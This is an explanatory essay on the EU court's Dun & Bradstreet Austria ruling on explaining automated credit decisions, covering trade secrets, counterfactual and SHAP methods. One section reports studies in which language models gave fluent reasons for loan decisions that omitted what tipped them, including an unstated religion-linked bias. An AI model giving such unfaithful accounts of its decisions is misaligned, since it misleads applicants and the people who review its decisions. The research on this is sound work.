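# The Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22) and the right to an explanation of automated decisions

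## How a refused phone contract reached the EU's highest court

A customer in Austria, whom the courts refer to only as CK, failed an automated credit assessment, so a mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month. Her attempt to learn how the assessment worked led to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions.

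The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It places duties on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to the people whose data it processes. The controller in CK's case was Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in credit assessments. Such a company uses personal data to compute a score that predicts how likely someone is to pay, and passes it to businesses deciding whether to take that person on as a customer. The GDPR's term for this kind of automated evaluation of a person is profiling.

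Credit agencies keep their formulas secret, but a separate Austrian case gives some idea of what goes into them. An order of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2024), Austria's Federal Administrative Court, summarises how one agency, unnamed in the published text, described its scores. The agency said it used data on payment history, debt collection, property auctions and insolvencies, as well as socio-demographic data such as age and occupational training. It assumed that young people had a higher risk of default. It said the detailed calculation was an essential trade secret.

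### The three provisions

Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone may ask a controller whether it is processing data about them and, if so, obtain the data and certain further information. Under Article 15(1)(h), that information includes "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling", as Article 22 describes it. "At least in those cases", the controller must also supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person. The GDPR does not define "meaningful" or "logic", and most of the litigation was about what those two words mean.

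Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to face decisions that a company reaches purely by automated means, for example by profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) read this right as a prohibition. An Advocate General is a member of the Court of Justice who gives a non-binding opinion before judgment. Under the exceptions to the prohibition, a company may take such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards of its own. The person must at least be able to have a human at the company intervene,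 express their point of view, and contest the decision. Article 22(4) sets stricter limits on decisions based on especially sensitive data.

The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" in recital 71, part of its preamble, but not in the list in Article 22(3). The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers. A recital can guide the reading of an article but creates no obligation of its own. Anyone claiming a right to an explanation therefore had to base the claim on an operative provision, and Article 15(1)(h) was the obvious candidate.

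Article 12(1) requires that anything a controller tells people under Article 15 be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". A page of equations that no customer could follow would fail this test, even if it were a complete answer.

### An order that nobody enforced

CK complained to the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), Austria's data protection authority. The DSB ordered Bisnode to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in its automated decision-making about her. The date and number of the DSB's decision do not appear in the judgment, the Advocate General's opinion or the Austrian court's reference to the Court of Justice.

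Bisnode challenged the order before the Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against DSB decisions. The company argued in essence that its algorithm was a trade secret and that it therefore owed CK nothing beyond what it had already told her. On 23 October 2019 the court ruled largely against Bisnode. According to Richard de la Tour, it upheld the DSB's decision in part. It found that Bisnode had infringed Article 15(1)(h) by failing to give CK meaningful information or, at the very least, sufficient reasons why it could not. The court gave Bisnode two weeks to provide one or the other, so the company could arguably have complied by giving better reasons for its refusal. Bisnode provided neither, and the decision became final.

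CK now had an enforceable decision and applied to the City of Vienna, which is responsible for enforcing such decisions there. The City's enforcement service rejected her application on 13 January 2020 on the ground that Bisnode had already given her enough information. The Federal Administrative Court had just held that the information was insufficient, and Bisnode had given her nothing more since.

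CK appealed to the Vienna Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the City's decisions. From then on, her opponent was the City of Vienna. The DSB, which had initially sided with her, was not a party, and the company took part only as a further party to the proceedings. The case carries Dun & Bradstreet Austria's name because Bisnode merged into what is now that company on 29 September 2021.

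In its reference to the Court of Justice, the Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) said bluntly that the City had exceeded its powers by reconsidering whether Bisnode owed anything more, because an enforcing authority has to carry out a final decision. Under Austrian procedural law, the court then had to issue the enforcement order itself in the City's place.

That was difficult because an Austrian enforcement order must be precise enough to leave no doubt about what the company has to do or whether it has done it. Since only the company could make this disclosure, the order also had to set a daily penalty until it complied. A court can hardly attach such a penalty to the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" without first establishing what they mean for a particular score, and the 2019 decision did not define them. Austrian law allows such vagueness if specialists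 in the field can work out what the decision requires, so the Vienna court appointed a university professor as an expert.

### The two versions of CK's creditworthiness

The court had a further reason to want precision. What the company had told CK was thin and, on its face, wrong.

Bisnode had sent CK a score and stated that, in calculating it, the company had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The Federal Administrative Court considered this too little for her to understand how the score had come about. That seems right, because she could not tell what value the company had assigned to each input or whether any had counted against her.

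The score showed that CK had very good credit standing, yet the operator, relying on Bisnode's assessment, had concluded that she was not creditworthy enough for a contract of 10 euros a month. The Vienna Administrative Court called the contradiction obvious and thought it highly probable that Bisnode's statements to the DSB and the Federal Administrative Court were untrue.

The court inferred this from the operator's refusal, and its reference does not reproduce the profile on which the operator acted. If the operator had misread the score or applied an unusually strict threshold, the same contradiction could have arisen without any false statement by Bisnode, though neither seems likely for so small a sum. The Court of Justice was more careful and referred to the result of the "actual" profiling, "assuming it to be established".

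### What the expert said CK must receive

The expert's report reached the Vienna court on 3 February 2022. It concluded that the 2019 decision was specific enough to enforce, on condition that the company disclosed at least the following:

- the data about CK that it had turned into factors, e.g. her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produces her score once the numbers are filled in;
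- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data for the same factor receive the same value.

A formula cannot use an address as it stands, so the company first has to convert each piece of information into a number. The expert described several ways of doing this. The company can use bands, so that everyone within a certain age range gets the same value, calculate the value with another formula, or look it up in a table or register. CK was to learn the lowest and highest possible value for each factor, and the points at which her own value would have changed. For example, if her age value covered everyone aged 30 to 39 (the figures are invented), she would see what value a customer aged 29 or 40 would have received.

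As a check, entering CK's values into the formula had to produce the score that Bisnode had actually computed for her, and that score had to make the conclusion about her creditworthiness understandable. According to the expert, CK needed this information to follow the profiling and to use her rights under Article 22(3) to comment on the decision and contest it.

She would still have had to trust the company's account. Many formulas can produce the same score, so a company could in principle construct one afterwards to fit. Other people's scores make this much harder, because an invented formula would have to fit them too. The expert therefore asked for comparison cases. The Court of Justice describes these as a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after CK's, all produced with the same calculation rule, whereas Richard de la Tour describes them as at least 25 comparable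 profiles, not anonymised, from about the same time.

Both descriptions come from the same longer passage of the report, which the Vienna Administrative Court quotes. The company was to list every score for an individual that it had issued in those twelve months under the same rule, and say for whom it had calculated each one. If the list contained fewer than 100 cases, the company was to extend the period until it reached 100. It then had to document all of these in the same way as CK's. Alternatively, it could give the court the list and ask it to select a smaller number, at least 25, to be documented in full. The company would have to justify in detail any score that departed from what the formula predicted. If doubts remained, an expert was to have access to the systems that had calculated the scores.

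### To Luxembourg and back

The Vienna court was inclined to order all of this if the GDPR gave CK a right to it. It argued that a right to information must be a right to true information, and that this right is empty if the person cannot check the controller's answers, since controllers could then give false ones. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second arguably doesn't show that CK herself had to see the material, because a court or an authority could check it instead. The Vienna court raised this possibility too, partly because the comparison cases contained other people's personal data.

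On 11 February 2022, eight days after receiving the report, the Vienna court put six questions to the Court of Justice. It asked how much a controller must reveal for its information to be meaningful, how this relates to the rights in Article 22(3), and whether the person must be able to verify the information. The other questions concerned other people's data and trade secrets, including an Austrian provision that generally denies access where it would endanger a trade secret.

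On 8 December 2022 the President of the Court of Justice suspended the case until the Court had decided *SCHUFA*, a case about whether a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision. After that judgment came on 7 December 2023, the Court asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer. The Vienna court said it did, because *SCHUFA* had not dealt with what a controller must disclose. The proceedings resumed on 14 February 2024. CK, the company, the European Commission and the Spanish, Dutch and Polish governments submitted written observations.

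On 1 July 2024, Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) also paused separate proceedings on the complaint against the unnamed credit agency until the Court of Justice had answered the Vienna court's questions. The Advocate General delivered his opinion on 12 September 2024, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

The judgment did not end CK's dispute. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release the Court of Justice of the European Union issued that day, explains that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case. The Vienna Administrative Court therefore still had to write the enforcement order, more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court had given Bisnode two weeks to comply. No final decision by the Vienna court has come to light.

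## What must be explained, and what this asks of AI models

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice merged the Vienna court's questions about "meaningful information" into the single question of whether someone subject to an automated decision can demand "an exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to her data. The Court essentially said yes, but dropped the word "exhaustive". As usual, it looked first at the wording of Article 15(1)(h), then at its context and finally at its purpose.

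### How the Court arrived at a right to an explanation

All language versions of an EU law have equal standing, and those of the GDPR differ slightly in how they express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful and the Romanian one relevant, while the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The German "aussagekräftig", like the English "meaningful", can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has a certain value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information arguably has to be useful, relevant and intelligible.

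The Court read "logic" just as broadly. In place of that word, the Czech text has a word for procedure and the Polish text a word for principles, which is apparently where the ruling's central phrase, "procedure and principles", comes from. The Court held that the wording of Article 15(1)(h) covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller automatically uses personal data to reach a result.

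The context mainly added a requirement of form, the plain-language rule in Article 12(1).

The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right of access. That right generally lets people check that data about them are correct and that the controller is processing the data lawfully. For automated decisions, the Court held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. It is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. The Court concluded from this purpose and from recital 71 that people have a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them.

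Scholars had argued since 2017 about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the two positions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the right exists, because Article 22 is a right not to be subject to certain decisions and recitals are not binding. Selbst and Powles held that the GDPR's rights in combination required explanation in practice. The Court has in effect sided with Selbst and Powles, but its ruling is consistent with recitals not being binding, because it based the right on Article 15(1)(h) and used recital 71 only to interpret it.

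### What the test requires and what it leaves out

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result. The explanation must give relevant information in a concise and intelligible form, and it must let the person understand which of their data the company used.

The Court held that a company cannot comply merely by sending the person a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because she could not be expected to follow either. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 had said only that a controller need not disclose its full algorithm. The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* that the Court went further, because under the ruling even disclosing the algorithm does not fulfil the company's duty. A company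 also cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

It is less clear how much detail a simplified explanation must keep. The expert in Vienna wanted CK to have the full formula, her own values and the intervals behind them, which would have let her recompute her score. Advocate General Richard de la Tour thought a company did not have to disclose anything so technical that only specialists could understand it, and he put algorithms in that category. But he expected the company to describe its method, its criteria and their weighting. He also thought the information had to be complete enough for the person to verify a consistent, causal link between these and the result.

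One explanation probably cannot do all of this. In a commentary on his opinion, the research programme AlgoSoc (2024) noted a tension between keeping an explanation short and plain and making the result objectively verifiable, especially when the algorithm is complex. It suggested that strictly requiring verifiability might push companies towards simpler models for decisions with serious consequences.

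The Court did not expressly adopt that requirement or impose a duty to state weights. It cited the page of the guidelines that covers controllers' duty to find simple ways of explaining their criteria. Richard de la Tour had also quoted a later page, which the Court did not mention, recommending that people be told the factors and their "weight" on an aggregate level. A blog post on European consumer law, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), concluded that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data.

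That is arguably too pessimistic. "All relevant information" can include weights if a person cannot understand the result without them, and what the Court said about CK's contradictory scores points the same way. It distinguished three things she might want:

- If she wants to check that the company has her personal data right, she can rely on the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1).
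- If the company prepared a different profile for the phone operator and never gave it to her, she can use the right of access to obtain that profile too.
- If the two results differ, an explanation of the difference is part of the "logic involved", and the company must explain how it arrived at the profile on which the operator acted.

The company had told CK that it gave her data "equal weighting", so it probably could not explain the difference without saying something about weights.

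The word "actually" also meets part of the Vienna court's demand for true information, because a clear account of something the company did not do is not enough. The Advocate General had proposed that the person must be able to tell from the explanation itself whether it is true, but the Court did not say this.

### An invented scorecard

Much depends on the form of the explanation. Suppose a credit agency adds up points for four factors and sets the pass mark at 60. An applicant has lived at her address for less than a year.

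| Factor | Her points | With three years at the address |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 | 20 |
| District | 10 | 10 |
| Time at address | 5 | 18 |
| Payment history | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 50 (fail) | 63 (pass) |

Under the bare formula, the score is the sum of the points for age, district, time at address and payment history. From this she can learn which data count, but not how many points she got for each or could have got. If the agency also gives her her own values and the intervals, as the expert wanted, she can reconstruct the result. A sum of four numbers is much simpler than the "complex mathematical formula" the Court had in mind, so the agency could probably just show her the completed sum with a few sentences of explanation.

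Even an accurate list of steps wouldn't explain to her why she failed. It would show only that the agency takes her date of birth from its file, works out her age, looks up the points for that age, does the same for the other factors, adds up the points and compares the total with 60.

The third option is a counterfactual explanation, which says how the result would have changed if certain data had been different. Here, the agency would tell her that with three years at her address she would have scored 63 and passed. The Court said that for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is short, and the agency can check it by running the changed data through the scorecard.

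But it leaves out her district. Suppose the best districts earn 25 points. Had she lived in one of them, she would have scored 65 and passed, even with less than a year at her address. If the agency mentions only her time at the address, she will probably conclude that she has to wait, and never ask why her district earned 15 points fewer than the best ones. That may be the point most worth contesting, and the agency would have kept it from her by choosing which counterfactual to send.

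The Court's test gives her some protection against this. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, so the agency would have to name the district too. One could also read the reference to a variation in "the personal data taken into account" as covering each factor in turn, though the Court did not say so explicitly.

A counterfactual can also be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows that when several reasons would each have been enough for a refusal, an explanation can be faithful to the rules behind it and still not tell the person how to reverse it. If the agency also failed everyone with an unpaid phone bill, and the applicant had one, three years at her address would raise her score to 63, but she would still fail.

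### Explaining a machine-learned model

The Court ruled on a credit score and did not assess any method for explaining AI models. Nothing in the judgment shows that Bisnode used machine learning, but the Court's test applies to automated decisions in general, including those made by machine-learning models.

Some of these models are readable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of logistic regression, which is at its core a weighted sum, much like the scorecard, that a trained person can follow. But a large neural network passes the data through many layers of calculation, and nobody can tell from its weights why someone was refused. Developers therefore use methods that construct an explanation afterwards.

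Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the result. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. To find the contribution of an applicant's district, the software keeps some of her other data, fills in the rest from other people's records, and compares the model's output with and without her own district. In principle it repeats this for every combination of the other inputs and takes a weighted average. A model with 20 inputs has 524,288 such combinations for each input, so the software usually tests only a sample of them.

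For a simple sum like the scorecard, the SHAP value of each factor is the applicant's points for it minus the comparison group's average. If that group averages 17 for age, 18 for district, 14 for time at address and 16 for payment history (again invented), its average score is 65. Her contributions are then +3, −8, −9 and −1, which add up to the 15-point difference between that average and her 50. Her district therefore hurt her almost as much as her short time at the address, which the counterfactual did not show. These values depend on the comparison group. If she were compared only with people from her own district, the same 10 points would count as no disadvantage.

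Counterfactual methods instead search for changes to the input, usually the smallest ones, that would reverse the model's decision. Some consider only changes that the person can make. In Górski's example, an applicant cannot become younger but may be able to cancel some credit cards.

Both kinds of method describe how the model's output responds when someone changes its input, but they don't record the calculation. This matters if the company must explain what it "actually applied". Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested whether SHAP gives the same explanation each time it is run. They kept the trained model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different sample of 100 comparison records. On a public credit dataset of 45,000 records, with a neural network as the model, the most important factor differed between two runs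 in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, the top factor stayed the same in about 96 to 97% of runs.

The sizes of the contributions changed little between runs. The ranking probably flips because several factors matter about equally, so a small shift can reorder them. A letter giving the customer her "three main reasons" would then make the method look more precise than it is, since another run might have produced different reasons for the same refusal. A company could reduce the problem by running the method several times and telling the customer when factors are nearly tied.

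Górski would drop technical explanations for consumers altogether. He thinks weights and formulas are of little use to them, and that overall weights can mislead, since a model may rely mostly on income in general while credit history decides a particular case. He wants companies to justify a refusal as a judge justifies a ruling, from the facts and the relevant rules, regardless of how the model reached its result. This would serve the Court's aim of helping people contest decisions, but it fits poorly with the requirement to explain what was "actually applied", because a company could write a good justification for a refusal that its model had reached on other grounds.

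### When a language model gives the reasons

Language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any decision, and a lender might use one to explain the output of a separate credit model. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested this and found that, without attributions to work from, language models' rankings of the important factors only partly matched the credit model. The language models may simply list factors that sound plausible for credit risk.

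When a language model makes the decision itself, its stated reasons may omit factors that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such factors by giving seven language models pairs of applications that differed in a single respect, including pairs based on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, the model cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one application but said good credit outweighed it in the other.

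An applicant who received that reasoning would have had a concise, intelligible explanation that left out what had tipped the decision.

Some evidence also supports such explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to judge cases from health, business and ethics and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each model would judge a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, but 5 to 15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

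These results are compatible. Explanations can be informative on average and still omit a factor that affects a few percent of decisions, and a court would want to know if that factor was religion. The average also offers limited reassurance to a person who receives only one explanation. Newer models have come out, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

Language models have also done badly at the kind of explanation the Court suggested. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict, for example, whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars from their age and education, and then say what would have changed the prediction. The researchers checked each answer by running the altered data through the same model. On the income task, 97% of the suggested changes reversed the prediction, but they were typically much larger than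 necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% of the suggestions reversed it. For the scorecard, this would be like telling the applicant to stay at her address for ten years when three would be enough, or telling her that one year is enough when it isn't.

To give a counterfactual explanation, a company can change the data, run the model again and report what happened. This seems much safer than relying on the model's own account of itself. Looking inside the model is not yet a substitute for rerunning it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried three tools that read a language model's internal activity, and none of them helped an AI agent predict which changes to the input would alter the model's behaviour.

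Even with good tests, someone has to decide what counts as a match between explanation and model. Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the stated reasons included a factor that had changed the decision, while Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether the reasons helped to predict other decisions. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared language models' explanations of loan predictions with SHAP values and often found disagreement, though SHAP is itself only an approximation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithfulness" is incompletely specified and that the choice of test needs its own justification. A court deciding whether a company explained what its model "actually applied" will also have to choose a test, and the Court of Justice has given it no criterion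 for choosing.

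## Trade secrets and other people's data

Someone has to see the calculation to check whether an explanation matches what a company did. There were two objections to showing it to CK. First, according to Richard de la Tour, the Vienna court pointed out that Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) and most legal writers treat a profiling algorithm as a trade secret. Second, the comparison cases the expert had asked for contained other people's credit profiles.

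The Court of Justice addressed trade secrets and other people's data in the second part of its ruling. If a company believes the explanation it owes contains either, it must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### What counts as a secret

Directive 2016/943, the EU's trade secrets law, sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can also qualify through the "precise configuration and assembly of its components". This helps credit agencies, because a formula that combines unpaid bills with thirty other factors in particular proportions can be secret even though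 everyone in the trade knows that unpaid bills matter.

The Court concluded that neither the right of access nor the protection of trade secrets automatically prevails. According to recital 35 of the Trade Secrets Directive, the trade secrets rules should not affect people's right of access to their data. Recital 63 of the GDPR gives secrecy more weight, since access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information". Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU or national law to restrict access to protect the rights of others, if the restriction respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate.

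### What happens when a company claims secrecy

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company claims that information it would have to give the person is a trade secret or contains other people's data.
2. It hands the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court.
3. That body weighs the rights and interests on both sides in the individual case.
4. It decides how far the person's right of access extends. It can order the company to disclose all of the material, part of it or none, but it cannot leave the person with no information at all.

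The Court based this mainly on *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21), its 2023 judgment in a Swedish civil dispute. That judgment held that a national court may ask to see personal data to weigh the interests involved, and may then authorise full or partial disclosure to the other side. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* extended this to trade secrets and to data protection authorities, and required the controller to hand over the disputed information to the authority or court.

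Under the 2019 decision, Bisnode could arguably have withheld the information if it had given better reasons for its refusal. Now it would also have to show an authority or court what it was withholding.

It is less clear when the company must hand over the information. The ruling can be read as requiring this whenever a company withholds something, even if nobody has complained. In a circular of 11 March 2025 to the trade association for Austrian credit agencies, the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB, 2025) said that companies invoking secrecy are to give it the information, where appropriate, so that it can weigh the interests. It also said it would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that failed to give access or to cooperate. In practice the weighing will probably start only with a complaint, so a customer who accepts the first refusal will not benefit from it.

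The procedure also covers only information that the company would otherwise owe the person. Since a formula alone is not an explanation, a company could argue that it doesn't owe the person the formula and therefore need not give it to the authority or court. This argument would be unlikely to succeed with the DSB, because Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR entitles authorities to obtain all the information they need for their tasks. A civil court has no such power under the GDPR and would have to rely on national rules of evidence.

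### The Austrian rule on secrecy

Before the ruling, Austrian companies could rely on paragraph 4(6) of the national Data Protection Act (Datenschutzgesetz, DSG), under which a person generally has no right of access if access would endanger a business or trade secret of the company or a third party. The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) precludes applying such a provision. EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

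The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, so one could have argued that the Austrian provision allowed for weighing, though the person seeking access would still have had to argue against a presumption of secrecy. The provision had another weakness, which the Court did not discuss. Under Article 23(2) of the GDPR, a law that restricts access must contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters such as the scope of the restriction and safeguards against abuse. Paragraph 4(6) is a single sentence and contains no such provisions.

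Austria does not appear to have repealed paragraph 4(6). JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 4 DSG*, a 2025 copy of the provision in an online legal database, still shows it as in force. *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), describes changes to the Act that the authority has proposed to the Ministry of Justice, but these are mainly procedural. The delay matters less because the DSB has told credit agencies that the provision is contrary to EU law. Still, a customer who receives a refusal citing paragraph 4(6) will see that it is still in the Act and may well give up.

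### Are conflicts rare?

Richard de la Tour expected the procedure to be needed only occasionally. He thought the EU legislature had already done most of the balancing, because companies do not have to disclose anything as technical as an algorithm, and an explanation in plain language will usually not reveal the trade secret. He thought the same applied to other people's data, because a company does not in principle have to provide it.

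This seems too optimistic. He also wanted companies to state how they weight their criteria, and credit agencies want to keep those weights secret. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled in 2014 that the weights are trade secrets, along with the algorithm. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German conference, objects that people cannot effectively use their safeguards against such black-box scoring.

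German courts have since disagreed about the weights. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment given two months after the ruling, ordered a credit agency to explain a series of scores to a woman whom several banks had refused a loan. For each score, the agency must say which of her data it used and what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items make no difference individually, it must group them and give the score without the whole group. Grouping is sensible because, if she had two unpaid bills and either was enough to give her a low score, removing only one would change nothing and both would look harmless.

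With the invented scorecard from the previous section, such an order would reveal the applicant's exact points for each factor. Assume that a missing item counts as zero points. The applicant, who scored 50, would learn that her score would have been 30 without her age, 40 without her district, 45 without her time at the address and 35 without her payment history. She could then subtract each of these scores from 50 to get her points for that factor.

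One such letter is of little use to a competitor. But if each of the four factors has ten bands, ten customers whose letters together cover every band could rebuild the entire table. With a complex model, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others, ten letters would reveal far less. The secrecy argument is therefore strongest for simple models, which are also the easiest to explain. An authority weighing the interests in a single case would have to consider how many similar letters the company will send.

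According to the headnote of the LG Bayreuth judgment, trade secrecy does not bar the claim. The court heard the woman and took no other evidence, so it apparently decided this without examining the agency's formula in confidence. One can defend this on the ground that the order leaves the formula itself undisclosed, but as the scorecard shows, it can still reveal the weights.

However, the law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that another German court denied any right to the specific weights, citing *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and expressly departed from two decisions of the Higher Regional Court of Dresden. Both Dresden cases were pending before the Bundesgerichtshof when the firm wrote. Each reading has some support in the Court of Justice's ruling, which left the question of weights open.

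In Austria, the DSB upheld a complaint against a credit agency on 14 October 2025. It ordered the agency to explain which personal data and which mathematical and statistical principles it used for the score, and how much each input mattered. The decision was not final when the DSB summarised it in its annual report, and the summary does not mention trade secrets. There is not yet a published decision in which a company handed over secret material and an authority or court weighed the interests and set out what the person could see, so it is hard to predict how much they would release.

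### What the person can still contest

If the DSB read Bisnode's formula in confidence and decided that CK had been told enough, she would have to trust its judgment. Richard de la Tour recounts that the Vienna court had warned that a person without the details may be unable to check the company's account or contest the automated decision. The court also saw a threat to CK's right to an effective remedy and a fair hearing under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

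The Vienna court therefore asked which rights she must keep if only the authority or court sees everything. It suggested a minimum that included her input data, the parameters and their influence on the score, and the reasons for her particular rating. The Court of Justice combined this question with several others and answered only that the authority or court must weigh the interests. It mentioned Article 47 only in restating *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, which limits disclosure to what the other side needs for the effective enjoyment of its rights under that article. Read literally, this sets an upper limit on what she receives, although it implies that she should receive what she needs.

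The company's safeguards are much clearer. Article 54(2) of the GDPR binds the members and staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, even after they leave. In trade secrets litigation, Article 9 of the Directive forbids participants from using or disclosing information the court has identified as confidential. It also allows courts to limit access to documents and hearings, and to release a version of the judgment without the secret passages.

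But Article 9 also protects the other side. The limited circle must include at least one natural person from each party and that party's lawyer, so in a dispute about a stolen formula, both sides could read the formula under a duty of confidentiality. CK's case is not a dispute of that kind, so the article does not give her this right directly. The Vienna court had looked to the article as a model, but the Court of Justice only quoted it and did not apply it.

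Letting CK's lawyer, or an expert she chose, see the material under a duty of secrecy would probably be fairer than having the authority review it alone, because someone on her side could then question the company's account. The judgment does not appear to rule this out. If the authority keeps the material to itself, it could at least tell her what kind of information it is withholding and why, and let her suggest points to check.

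The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court must verify that the company's explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice's answer mentions only weighing the competing interests. The omission is odd because the company's explanation was probably wrong, though an authority can hardly judge how much more CK needs to see without checking whether what she has already received is true.

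Confidential review works better for other people's data. The authority can apply the company's formula to the comparison cases itself, and CK does not need to know whose they are. Richard de la Tour suggested that a company could give her anonymised examples, but removing the names would not be enough if a profile still contained a date of birth, sex and address. The company could instead list only the points. Given a row with 20, 10, 5 and 15 points and a total of 50, CK could check the sum while learning little about the person. She could not check whether 20 was the correct value for that person's age. Someone who can see the date of birth, such as the authority, would have to do that.

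### Who can examine the model

All of this assumes that the authority can understand what it receives. At the end of 2025 the DSB had 58 people, including interns and temporary workers. Its budget was due to fall from 6.1 million euros in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026, and it described delays in handling complaints as unavoidable. It also said it could not carry out its additional tasks, including those under the EU's AI Act, without more staff, especially people with technical training. Examining a scoring model closely takes the same skills, although complaints about credit scores are not among those additional tasks. The Vienna court had needed a university professor to establish what Bisnode had to disclose.

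For a large neural network, an authority would probably do better to demand access to the running system than to study its weights. It could then check the company's explanation by rerunning the case with changed data, which takes far less expertise. But this works only if the company has kept the version that made the decision, because a newer one may produce a different result.

### Models bought from a supplier

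A lender that uses a supplier's model to make automated decisions must still provide the explanation if it is the controller. The Court of Justice made no exception for models bought from a supplier, and it rejected paragraph 4(6) for third parties' secrets as well as the company's own. The supplier's secrets must therefore be weighed in the same way.

However, the lender may not have the information, such as the supplier's formula. A careful lender would therefore require the supplier by contract to help with explanations, keep old versions of the model and give an authority confidential access. A lender that uses a language model over the internet will not have the weights, but it will have its own instructions to the model, the customer's data and the output. It can also rerun the case with changed data for as long as the supplier offers that version. For most customers, this would be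 more useful than the weights.

Blasek describes how a bank can give a customer no explanation because it says it made no automated decision of its own, while the credit agency supplies only general information about how it produces scores. Reed Smith advises companies to make sure, and be able to show, that scores are only one of several factors in a decision. A company that can show this can argue that there was no automated decision to explain, so it may never have to submit its trade secrets to anyone.

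## Who can claim an explanation, and how the ruling has been applied

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The Court rejected an argument that credit agencies had long given people who wanted an explanation, that the agency only calculates a score and the bank or shop makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made this argument after a bank refused someone a loan because of a low SCHUFA score, as JD Supra reported when the case went to the Court in 2021.

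The Court wanted to close a gap. If the bank's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation. The bank would owe her one but would usually not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

However, not every score is an automated decision. A bank that rejects everyone below a fixed cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score. This is harder to say of a bank whose employee reads the score alongside payslips and old accounts, and harder still when nobody knows how the recipient used the score. The Austrian dispute is mostly about scores whose use is unknown.

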